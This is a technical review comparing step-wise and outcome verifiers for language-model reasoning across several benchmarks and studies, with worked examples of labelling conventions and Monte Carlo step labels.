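Lee and colleagues attribute much of the step-wise verifiers' weakness to trace length. They sorted MMLU-Pro traces by length into eight groups, from 1–2 steps to 14–162 steps, and measured F1 in each. As traces got longer, the step-wise verifiers fell well behind the outcome verifiers.

F1 falls partly because longer traces are less often correct, and F1 drops when correct traces become rarer even if the verifier is just as accurate. For example, a verifier that accepts 80% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones has an F1 of 83 when 60% of traces are correct, but 62 when only 20% are. This affects all four verifiers, so the widening gap between them is better evidence than the decline of any one.

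The fixed pass mark may also have widened the gap, since a long correct trace can fail at 0.5 under the minimum rule and still outrank the other candidates. Best-of-N selection has no pass mark. Lee and colleagues therefore provide a more useful test when they compare each verifier's gain over majority voting in a subject with the average number of steps in that subject's traces:

| Verifier | Correlation between average length and gain |
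|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | 0.316 |
| Discriminative step-wise | −0.058 |
| Generative outcome | 0.399 |
| Generative step-wise | −0.608 |

Each correlation is based on fourteen points, one per subject. With so few points, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the generative step-wise verifier's is. The discriminative step-wise verifier's correlation of −0.058 is practically zero, so there is little sign that it helped less in subjects with longer traces. Subjects also differ in many ways besides trace length. For example, engineering traces are longer than history traces, but they also contain more calculation.

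The length explanation also doesn't easily account for the near-tie between the discriminative verifiers. The theorem on compounding error applies to both the generative and discriminative step-wise verifiers, yet the discriminative one performed about as well as its outcome-level counterpart. Perhaps the traces were too short for compounding to matter. Seven of the eight groups contain traces of at most 13 steps, and the last combines traces of 14 to 162 steps. Models built for long reasoning write much longer traces, and we can infer little from these results about how the gap would grow on them.

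### Right answers after a wrong step

Step-wise verifiers might also reject traces where the model makes a mistake and then fixes it. To test this, Lee and colleagues took the 15.3% of ProcessBench traces that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which they call "aha" traces. Both step-wise verifiers had much lower F1 scores on these traces than the outcome verifiers did. A larger base model improved the outcome verifiers but made the step-wise verifiers worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger step-wise verifiers follow the first-error convention more closely.

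Every trace in this test has the right final answer, so there are no wrong answers to reject. On the standard definition, F1 then depends only on the share of traces the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts 60% scores 75, and one that accepts all of them scores 100. The test measures leniency towards traces with a wrong step, and a verifier can score high without noticing that the solver corrected itself.

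Some of the traces reached the right answer by luck, and others recovered from an error. Lee and colleagues don't separate the two, so we can't tell how many of the rejections were wrong. A larger step-wise verifier might score lower simply because it finds more of the real errors.

Luck may play a part. *PRIME* (2026), which covers mathematics and engineering, reports that models trained with a reward that also required consistent reasoning did better than models rewarded only for the right answer. It attributes the difference to lucky guesses that the answer-only reward had encouraged. Lucky guesses should be more common on MMLU-Pro than on open-answer mathematics problems, because a blind guess among ten options is right a tenth of the time.

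The outcome verifiers' success on these traces is also odd given their training. In the mathematics experiments, solutions were labeled "correct" for training only if every step was correct, so the labels didn't teach the verifiers to accept solutions with corrected mistakes. Under that rule, they should have rejected every trace in the test. They may have learned to judge the final answer anyway, since most of the flawed solutions in PRM800K also end in a wrong answer, and a verifier that relied mainly on the answer would match most of the labels.

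Lee and colleagues tested whether the outcome verifiers had simply memorised the answers to these problems. They kept the last step of each trace and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other traces. If the verifiers were only recognising the answer, this should have made no difference, but their scores dropped sharply, and by more with the larger base model. So the outcome verifiers do use the earlier steps. The control doesn't show that they can follow a correction, because text from another solution is easier to detect.

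### Noisy step labels

To test the effect of label noise, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of traces affected and the chance of flipping each label within them. They then retrained the step-wise verifiers and tested them on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The discriminative step-wise verifier got much worse, while the generative one was fairly robust.

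Step labels are fragile because the chance of a labeling error grows with the number of steps. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, a correct ten-step trace has every step labeled correctly only 35% of the time. In the other 65%, a correct step is marked as the first wrong one, and under the first-error convention the verifier learns nothing from the steps after it. An outcome label with the same error rate would be right 90% of the time.

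Lee and colleagues suggest that the noise may stop a generative verifier from memorising its training data. Consensus filtering is another possible explanation. If they added the noise before filtering, a flipped label would often disagree with QwQ-32B's check, and the filter would discard the example. The discriminative verifier has no such filter.

This experiment suggests that label noise could plausibly hurt discriminative step-wise verifiers on MMLU-Pro, but it doesn't measure how noisy the MMLU-Pro labels are. A language model's labeling mistakes are also unlikely to be random. It may misjudge the same kind of legal argument every time, and a verifier trained on its labels could learn to make the same mistake.

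### The missing long traces

Noise alone didn't explain the generative step-wise verifier's results, so Lee and colleagues examined the consensus filter. A check of a long trace has more step verdicts to get right, so it is more likely to disagree with at least one label. The filter kept 51% of the checks for the generative outcome verifier but only 28% of those for the step-wise verifier. In engineering, which lost the most, it kept 13.5%.

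The traces that survived filtering were shorter than those in the test set. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average change in length, in steps, that would give the training traces the same distribution of lengths as the test traces. The distance was 0.2 steps before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative outcome verifier's training set and 3.1 for the step-wise verifier's, and it reached 12.7 in engineering. But in mathematics, filtering brought the lengths in the step-wise training set closer to those in the test set.

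The generative step-wise verifier also gained less in subjects with a larger mismatch, with a correlation of −0.625. For the other verifiers, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.35. But the mismatch is largest in subjects with long traces, such as engineering and chemistry, so the correlation of −0.625 may reflect much the same pattern as the −0.608 correlation for average length. It can't be used to determine whether mismatch or length explains the smaller gains.

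Lee and colleagues tried two repairs, which are more informative. In one, they relabeled the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, replacing about 60% of the labels. In the other, they relaxed the filter so that a check no longer had to locate the first wrong step exactly.

| Verifier | Checks kept | Length mismatch, in steps | Best of 16, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative step-wise, original | 28.0% | 3.1 | 64.3% |
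| Generative step-wise, relabelled | 44.0% | 3.3 | 64.8% |
| Generative step-wise, relaxed filter | 45.5% | 2.0 | 64.8% |
| Generative outcome | 51.1% | 0.5 | 70.0% |

A shortage of training examples was probably not the main reason the original step-wise verifier did worse than the outcome verifier. It had only about half as many examples, but relaxing the filter removed most of that difference and a third of the length mismatch, and closed only about a tenth of the accuracy gap. The length mismatch could still matter, since a difference of two steps remained.

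Relabelling helped the discriminative step-wise verifier a little more, raising it from 65.6% to 66.6%, which put it 1.2 points ahead of the discriminative outcome verifier. Better labels might therefore turn the near-tie between these two into a small lead for the step-wise verifier, although the generative outcome verifier would still be well ahead.

### Both generative verifiers check the steps

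The winning verifier is called an outcome verifier, but it also examines the reasoning. Lee and colleagues prompt it to grade the solution while "verifying correctness step by step". In a training example about whether a shopper has a duty to warn a stranger, the check goes through the solution's reasons for rejecting each option, then raises and settles a doubt about the law before giving one verdict. The study therefore compares two ways of training a verifier to check steps, and doesn't show that checking them is useless.

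One difference is that the outcome verifier can flag a questionable step, read on and then judge the step harmless. The step-wise verifier must label each step "correct" or "incorrect", and at the first "incorrect" it stops and rejects the whole trace. A single false alarm therefore decides the result of that check, though averaging ten checks softens the effect.

The verifiers also differ in their training data. Following Khalifa and colleagues, Lee and colleagues cut off each flawed trace at its first wrong step when they train the generative step-wise verifier, but they test it on complete traces. Flawed training traces therefore often lack a final answer, which correct ones always have. The verifier could learn to treat a missing answer as a sign of a mistake, which would not help on complete traces. The same design worked well in mathematics, so this can't be the full explanation, but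 the study doesn't rule it out as a contributing factor.

A cleaner experiment would train both generative verifiers on the same complete traces and written checks, and change only the form of the verdict. If the step-wise version still did worse, the cause would be requiring a verdict on every step. If it did as well as the other verifier, the choice of training examples would be the more likely cause of the original gap.

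### Other results outside mathematics

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the four-way comparison yet. The most relevant contrary evidence comes from *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which built a much better step-wise verifier from the same MMLU-Pro traces. In nine subjects far from mathematics, weighted majority voting with this verifier beat plain majority voting by 6.5 points. The gain was 2.2 points with the verifier from Zeng and colleagues, and 0.5 with step-wise verifiers trained on mathematics.

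The first version of the paper, *ContextPRM* (2025), describes two changes to the usual method. First, the verifier is given only the question, the previous step and the current step, and judges whether the transition between the two steps is sound. Second, GPT-4o mini relabelled the traces, marking a step as bad if it was false, misread the question, didn't follow or led off topic. It found a mistake in 25% of the traces previously labelled flawless, and an earlier first mistake in 57% of the others.

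Each change alone added about a point or less to the older verifier's accuracy in the nine subjects, but together they added 4.3 points. In mathematics, the combination lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. *ContextPRM* attributes the gain to learning logical flow instead of facts about a subject. As support, it reports that training on philosophy or psychology alone improved results across subjects more than training on history or physics did.

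The paper's own examples complicate that interpretation. One question is which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The correct answer is riboflavin, but a step in one solution gives it as biotin. The new verifier scores that step 0.01, while the older one scores it 0.98. The mistake is a false statement about biochemistry and the logic that follows from it is sound, so the new verifier evidently still relies on facts.

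The design also has a drawback, because training labels every step after the first bad one as wrong, but the verifier has access to only one previous step. If the mistake is in step 2, the verifier must learn to reject the move from step 6 to step 7 without access to step 2.

*ContextPRM* doesn't include an outcome verifier, so it doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' ranking. It does show that a better discriminative step-wise verifier can be built from these traces than theirs, which follows the older recipe. The two studies' gains over majority voting aren't comparable because the studies used different base models and different numbers of candidate solutions.

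*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) supports the idea that false alarms are common on MMLU-Pro. It tested whether verifiers could find the first wrong step in a trace, or correctly report that there was none. A verifier trained on step labels found the first wrong step in 77% of flawed traces, but it also reported an error in 64% of traces with no labelled mistake. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the labels came from a model.

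In the same experiment, another verifier was trained with only one label per trace, indicating whether it contained a mistake. This verifier scored 46.0 on F1 (here the harmonic mean of the two success rates), compared with 49.5 for the verifier trained on full step labels. Most of the ability to locate mistakes in these subjects therefore didn't depend on training labels that showed where the mistakes were. But the single labels were derived from the step labels, so the result doesn't show that labels based on an answer key would work as well.

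*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) appears to contradict Lee and colleagues because it defines its terms differently. In mathematics and programming, its "process-based" judges, which are given the full reasoning, consistently beat its "outcome-based" judges, which are given only the final answer. By that definition, all four verifiers in the fourteen-subject study are process-based. The result is good evidence for giving a verifier the full reasoning, but it doesn't show whether to label individual steps.

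Programming may be similar enough to mathematics for the earlier findings to apply to it too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that step-wise verifiers trained on mathematics did about as well on programming problems as those trained on code. Zeng and colleagues had found that step-wise verifiers trained on mathematics performed poorly in other subjects.

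Researchers have continued to build step-wise verifiers for medicine. *MedPRMBench* (2026) cites one, Med-PRM, that looks up medical sources while judging each step and reportedly reaches over 80% on MedQA with 8-billion-parameter models. Looking up sources might prevent some of the factual errors that hurt a verifier working from memory. Lee and colleagues did not give any of their verifiers access to sources.

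The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that medicine, finance and science need step-level supervision, because a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning can still harm a patient. The MedQA test doesn't address this argument about what a verifier should check, since it gives a lucky diagnosis the same credit as a well-reasoned one. A hospital that wants sound reasoning would need a test in which clinicians judge the reasoning, and the generative outcome verifier might not perform best on it.

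## Can step-wise verifiers judge long traces that correct themselves?

Most step-wise verifiers were trained on traces that don't recover after a mistake. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 instead try an approach, reconsider it, and go back to correct it, often over thousands of words, and then usually write a short, tidy solution. Existing step-wise verifiers often reject traces that recover from a mistake, and they are poor at finding mistakes in the thinking before the final solution. Better labelling rules seem to help, but the tests so far don't show how much of the improvement comes from the rules.

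### Four kinds of error in one trace

Suppose a reasoning model works on Tim's streaming problem like this:

| Step | What it is | Label under the first-error convention | Label if an error can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tim pays 60 dollars for cable. | Sound | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Netflix costs 10 dollars. | Sound | Correct | Correct |
| 3. The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars. | Error, corrected later | Wrong | Wrong |
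| 4. Streaming costs 10 + 8 = 18 dollars. | Inherited error | Wrong or unchecked | Wrong |
| 5. Maybe use yearly totals: cable costs 720 dollars. No, the question is about a month. | Abandoned branch | Wrong or unchecked | Correct |
| 6. Wait, the two services cost 10 dollars each, so the bundle costs 20 × 80% = 16 dollars. | Correction | Wrong or unchecked | Correct |
| 7. Streaming costs 10 + 16 = 26 dollars, less than a third of the cable bill. | Harmless error | Wrong or unchecked | Wrong, strictly speaking |
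| 8. Tim saves 60 − 26 = 34 dollars. | Sound | Wrong or unchecked | Correct |

A generative verifier that stops at the first error approves steps 1 and 2, then rejects the trace at step 3 without checking step 6. A discriminative step-wise verifier scores all eight steps, but if it gives step 3 a score of 0.05, the trace scores 0.05 under the minimum rule and at most 0.05 under the product rule. A whole-trace verifier can take into account step 6, where the trace corrects 8 dollars to 16, and give the trace a high score, such as 0.9.

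The corrected error in step 3 shouldn't count against the finished trace, because the answer no longer depends on it. But step 3 should still get a low score while the model is writing, because a search would do better to continue from a trace without the error. A step label and a verdict on the whole trace can therefore differ and both be correct.

The abandoned branch in step 5 wastes words but does no other harm. This would be true even if it contained a miscalculation.

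The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, but it uses a wrong number from an earlier step. A trace should fail if its final answer still depends on an inherited error like this, as it would if the model had stopped there and answered 42. In this trace, the final answer doesn't depend on the error because the model later drops the 8 dollars.

The harmless error in step 7 is harder to classify. The claim is false, since 26 is about 43% of 60, but no later step uses it. A verifier that only has to pick the right answer can ignore the error, but one that certifies the reasoning should flag it because a reader might rely on the claim.

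Tools complicate the rule about corrected errors. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that a model that uses tools can send a wrong email or delete an essential file, and no later step can undo that. A verifier should penalise such a step even if the model notices its mistake and finishes the task.

### How verifiers treat corrected traces

*Beyond the First Error* tested three open verifiers on flawless long traces. These verifiers did worse on traces that contain wrong steps, correct them and end in the right answer.

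| Verifier | Accepts traces with no wrong steps | Accepts self-corrected traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Leniency may explain why Qwen's verifier looks fairly robust. In a separate test on individual steps, it approved 97% of correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it approved were correct. As in Lee and colleagues' recovery test, a verifier can look robust here by missing the original mistake.

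### Finding errors in raw thinking

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark built from 1,236 long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the traces, which average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 grouped each trace's paragraphs into an average of 16 sections, each covering one sub-task. People then marked whether each section was correct, whether it was useful, whether it tried a new strategy and whether it reconsidered earlier work.

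About 68% of the model's attempts to reconsider its work didn't lead to the right answer. So a verifier can't treat "wait" as a sign that the model has fixed something. The figure may not be typical, though, because He and colleagues favoured traces that were likely to contain errors.

One study compared step-wise verifiers with general language models that read the whole trace and listed the faulty sections. The best general model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8 out of 100 for identifying faulty sections. The best step-wise verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2, and its 72-billion-parameter version scored 26.4. Reasoning models had no clear advantage as judges at the time, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0.

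He and colleagues also ranked the sections of each trace by score. The section that Qwen's smaller verifier scored lowest was faulty only 49% of the time, the best result of any step-wise verifier they tested. With that verifier, the minimum rule would therefore score about half of these traces by a correct section.

On DeltaBench, the general models got worse as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000, while the step-wise verifiers scored lower but varied less with length. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that step-wise verifiers fall behind on long traces, because DeltaBench scores each section separately and never combines the scores into a verdict on the whole trace, so false alarms don't add up.

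The judges in DeltaBench date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. But the gap between judging sections and judging traces doesn't depend on which models were tested.

### Polished proofs by stronger models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on harder material in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write exam-style solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions.

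Under the strict marking scheme, a step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or followed from an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct in every step.

Verifiers had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of their success rates on solutions with errors and solutions without them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 verifiers tested on Hard2Verify, with 69.7.

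The weaker general models mostly failed by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1's results on individual steps imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. In one case, the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only a single value. Compounding false alarms can't explain such failures, because a verifier this lenient would pass most long proofs, whether correct or incorrect.

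Asking for a verdict on every step helped the strongest judges. When Pandit and colleagues located the first error from a list of step verdicts, instead of asking for it directly, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suggest that the list makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps well.

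Longer checking also helped. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 on individual steps at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. But a majority vote over as many as sixteen quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single check, and voting can't reveal a gap in a proof if all the checks miss it.

Hard2Verify doesn't test self-correction directly. Its solutions average only about nine steps, and models wrote them up after thinking. The drop in scores from ProcessBench could come from harder problems, subtler mistakes or stricter marking. The results do show that a tidy format alone doesn't make a solution easy to verify.

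### Long tool-use trajectories

Fan and colleagues tested newer judges on tool use. Their benchmark, published in March 2026, contains 1,000 trajectories, each a record of a model's messages and tool calls during a task. Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted 200 tasks in multi-step question answering, web research, tool calling and customer service.

Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong or harmful (−1). They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. The neutral label covers cases such as a reasonable web request that returns an error page. An agent often has to explore like this, and labelling every step "correct" or "wrong" would either reward or punish it for exploring.

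After a wrong step, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. The instructions for the judging models also allow a 0 for a false statement if nothing later relies on it. So the benchmark treats most of the errors in Tim's trace much as the analysis above suggests.

The 20 judges included versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and smaller open models. These are general language models prompted to label every step after receiving the full trajectory, not verifiers trained on step labels. Gemini 3 Flash with thinking did best, labelling 81.6% of steps correctly and matching the experts on the first wrong step, or on there being none, in 65.8% of trajectories. The best open model in the Qwen and Llama families reached 68.5% and 52.0% on these two measures.

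Fan and colleagues then looked at the longest quarter of the trajectories from each source of tasks:

| Measure | Fall on the longest quarter, across judges |
|---|---|
| Steps labelled correctly | 3.8 to 13.5 points |
| First wrong step identified correctly | 10.8 to 21.7 points |

Every judge got worse, more so at finding the first error than at labelling steps in general. Frontier models mostly declined less than small open ones, though Gemini 3 Flash degraded substantially with thinking turned off and stayed relatively stable with it on.

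Factors other than length probably contribute too. In three of the four task sources, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter likely contains more errors and harder tasks. A longer trajectory also has more steps where the first error could occur. Judges tend to approve steps, which helps them on trajectories with no errors and hurts them on the rest.

The step labels were still useful for choosing among attempts. On web-research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, Fan and colleagues chose among eight attempts at each question. One method picked an attempt that the judge considered successful overall. Another used the step labels to choose among the attempts that passed that overall verdict. Adding the step labels raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, and from 56.6% to 58.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. Majority voting got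 49.1%. These results suggest using step labels to refine a whole-trace verdict instead of replacing it.

### Checking the tidy version instead

A developer could avoid the problem of self-correction by extracting a compact solution from the long trace and checking only that. Xu, Wu and colleagues tried this in *RedStar* (January 2025) while preparing long traces to train a reasoning model. They discarded solutions with wrong answers, then had a critic model look for the first wrong step in each compact solution, using five samples and a vote. The strict version of the training data kept only solutions with no detected errors, while the loose version allowed up to two.

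They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and compared it with the same model trained without the step check. All figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Step check on training data | Hard MATH problems | Olympiad | College | High-school league | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 55.0 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, strict | 79.2 | 56.4 | 43.1 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 53.1 |
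| Qwen2.5-14B, loose | 79.8 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 52.7 |
| o1-mini, strict | 78.8 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| o1-mini, loose | 77.5 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 52.7 |

Xu and colleagues titled their account of these filters "A Bitter Failure". No filter clearly beat the baseline, and the stronger critic combined with the strict rule had the lowest average. They suggest that long reasoning may already leave fewer of the errors these checks are meant to catch. They also say that o1-mini struggled to find errors in solutions to the harder problems, and checking many-step reasoning across different tasks remains unsolved.

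The critic may also have had little left to filter, because the answer key had already removed every solution with a wrong answer. The critic could help only by finding solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. A strict filter might also remove good solutions to the hardest problems, as consensus filtering seems to have done in the fourteen-subject study, but Xu and colleagues don't report what their filter removed. Their experiment shows that this filter didn't improve training data, but it doesn't test whether checking compact solutions would help a verifier choose among answers.

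Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, compared scoring the thinking with scoring the final response. From 59,000 traces written by Gemini, they used a verifier's average step score to select 1,000, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the selection:

| Training traces chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
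| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, scoring the thinking | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the thinking | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the final response | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |

Compared with random selection, the older verifier chose worse training data and the large Qwen verifier chose much better data, even when it scored the thinking. Having the Qwen verifier score the final response instead gave a small further gain of one AIME question and four MATH500 problems.

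Zou and colleagues argue that thinking differs from the solutions verifiers train on because it branches back and its steps connect less smoothly. They found that Qwen's scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini traces overlapped heavily for the thinking and separated more clearly for the final responses. But separating two models' traces isn't necessarily the same as separating good reasoning from bad. Using the mean, which suits long traces poorly, may also be part of the problem.

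### Labels that let an error end

*Beyond the First Error* replaces the first-error convention with two rules. A step that builds on a mistake is wrong ("error propagation"). A step after a mistake is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors ("error cessation"). These rules produce the last column of labels in Tim's trace.

The method can give a corrected trace a high score because it uses the last step's score as the score of the whole trace. New labels alone would not be enough. Step 3 is still wrong, so a perfect verifier would give it a low score, and the minimum or product of the step scores would also be low. The last step scores low if the error still affects it, but it can score high if the model has corrected the error. The trace's score is therefore close to the one an outcome verifier would give, although the training labels cover every step.

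To train the verifier, the researchers had a reasoning model label the steps of long solutions according to these rules, which produced 1.7 million training examples. They compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter verifier with others on traces from a small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to write long reasoning:

| Verifier | MATH500, best of 64 | MATH500, step-by-step search | AIME 2024, best of 64 | F1 on step labels |
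|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 71.2% | 68.2% | 13.3% | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6% | 73.8% | 16.7% | 76.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 77.8% | 70.2% | 26.7% | 52.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 75.4% | 74.0% | 13.3% | 51.2 |
| *Beyond the First Error* | 81.6% | 75.0% | 26.7% | 82.8 |

The new verifier led or tied in every comparison. It led by 3.8 points, or 19 problems, in best-of-64 selection on MATH500, and by five problems in search.

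The comparison favours the new verifier in two ways. It was trained on traces from the model whose answers it was judging. The test also used only each verifier's score for the last step, which suits labels that can mark steps as correct again once an error has been fixed, but not labels like PRM800K's.

A better-controlled comparison trained two verifiers on the same solutions, about a million steps in total. One learned from the new labels, and the other from labels based on whether sampled continuations reached the right answer. With 64 candidates, the verifier trained on the new labels scored 78.6%, against 76.0% for the other. The choice of solutions can't explain this gap, but the new labels differed both in their rules and in using a language model's judgement instead of sampled continuations. To isolate the effect of the rules, the same language model would also have to label the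 solutions under the first-error convention.

Fan and colleagues tested error propagation in another way, by telling their judges either to carry an error forward until the agent fixed it or to judge each step independently. These are the results of choosing among eight attempts on GAIA:

| Judge | Errors carried forward | Steps judged independently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
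| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |

The rule of carrying errors forward helped two of the three judges and hurt the third, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking turned off. A judge that wrongly flags an early step will also penalise good steps that depend on it, so the rule requires an accurate judge. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, in which case the largest difference is seven questions.

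### Training on the thinking itself

Zou and colleagues instead trained a verifier on 10,000 pairs of thinking and final response. Each thinking step gets three scores: its similarity in meaning to the corresponding step of the final response, its quality according to a strong model such as GPT-4o, and how well it follows from the step before. If the three scores are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the reward for the step is

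$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k r_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

A separate reward covers the trace as a whole.

This design could reward the wrong steps. "The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars" closely resembles "The bundle costs 20 × 80% = 16 dollars", so the mistake could score well on similarity. The formula also gives the highest score the most weight. If the mistaken step gets 0.9 for similarity, 0.1 for quality and 0.5 for coherence, its reward is about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a plain average. The formula also pairs steps in the thinking with steps in the response by position, even though detours make the thinking longer. Tim's trace has eight steps, while a tidy solution needs five.

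Zou and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter verifier improved accuracy by 12.1% on average when it selected training data, 4.5% in reinforcement learning and 6.3% in choosing answers. On Hard2Verify, an outside test, it did worse than Qwen's ordinary verifier of the same size, scoring 28.7 against 32.5 at finding the first error and 22.4 against 42.4 at labelling individual steps. Hard2Verify contains polished proofs rather than the raw thinking the new verifier was designed for, so these scores don't refute the reported gains, but they do suggest that training on thinking didn't make the verifier better at finding errors in general.

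### Checking a step against its premises

Another proposal, from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains*, is to check each step only against the earlier statements it relies on. In Tim's trace, the verifier would check step 4 against steps 2 and 3. The addition in step 4 is valid, so it could label that step as valid reasoning from an incorrect premise and mark only step 3 as an error.

With the same links, a verifier could work backwards from the answer. Step 8 uses steps 1 and 7, step 7 uses steps 2 and 6, and step 6 uses the question. The answer doesn't depend on steps 3, 4 and 5, so the verifier could ignore them when judging the whole trace. To ignore the false claim in step 7 as well, it would need links finer than whole steps, because that step also contains the 26 dollars that the answer depends on.

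Checking only the steps that the answer depends on also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a flawless 100-step trace passes 13% of the time when every step is checked. If the answer depends on only 20 of those steps and the verifier checks only those, the trace passes 67% of the time.

The right premises are hard to find. Suppose step 6 corrects an error in step 3. If the verifier links step 7 to step 3 instead of step 6, it will fault the answer for an error the model has already fixed. If it overlooks a premise, it can miss a real error. *ContextPRM* avoids this search by giving its verifier only the previous step, but it loses any premises that appear earlier. Long thinking makes the links harder to find because a model often returns to an idea many paragraphs later without making clear which version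 it is using.

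## Where do step labels come from, and how much does their noise matter?

Step labels come from people, from a language model acting as a judge, or from Monte Carlo estimation. Monte Carlo estimation continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Label noise matters little when a verifier chooses among finished answers, but a lot when the verifier has to find the wrong step. Two papers from September 2026 get good step judgements mostly or entirely from outcome labels.

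| Source | Cost | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| People | Highest, and slow to extend to new subjects | Disagreement over doubtful or thinly justified steps |
| Language model as judge | One long reply per trace | Approving steps with errors that the model overlooks |
| Monte Carlo estimation | Several continuations per step, plus an answer key | Approving wrong steps that the model recovers from, and rejecting correct steps that it can't build on |

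Monte Carlo estimation takes far more compute on longer traces, because every step needs its own continuations and each continuation runs to the end of the solution. With eight continuations per step, labelling a 10-step trace requires generating about 360 more steps, and labelling a 100-step trace requires about 39,600.

### A Monte Carlo example

Suppose a developer labels Tim's original trace, which wrongly ends in 42 dollars, by having a model continue it eight times from each step. The counts are invented.

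| Continue after | Endings in 34 | Soft label | Hard label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cable costs 60 dollars | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Netflix costs 10 dollars | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct | Correct |
| 3. The bundle costs 8 dollars | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct | Wrong |
| 4. Streaming costs 18 dollars | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct | Wrong |
| 5. Tim saves 42 dollars | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

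A step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is "correct" if at least one does. Step 3 is wrong, but its hard label is "correct" because three continuations corrected the price to 10 dollars per service. The hard labels therefore place the first mistake at step 5 instead of step 3.

The opposite happens on hard problems. Suppose the first step of an olympiad solution is correct, but the model can finish the proof from there only 5% of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%, so the correct step usually gets the label "wrong".

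Both mistakes arise because Monte Carlo estimation measures a particular model's chance of success from a given point. A stronger model would raise that chance without changing whether the step is correct. Sampling more continuations doesn't fix this. If a model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the probability that the step's hard label is "correct" rises from 34% with four continuations to 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64.

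### The first automatic labels

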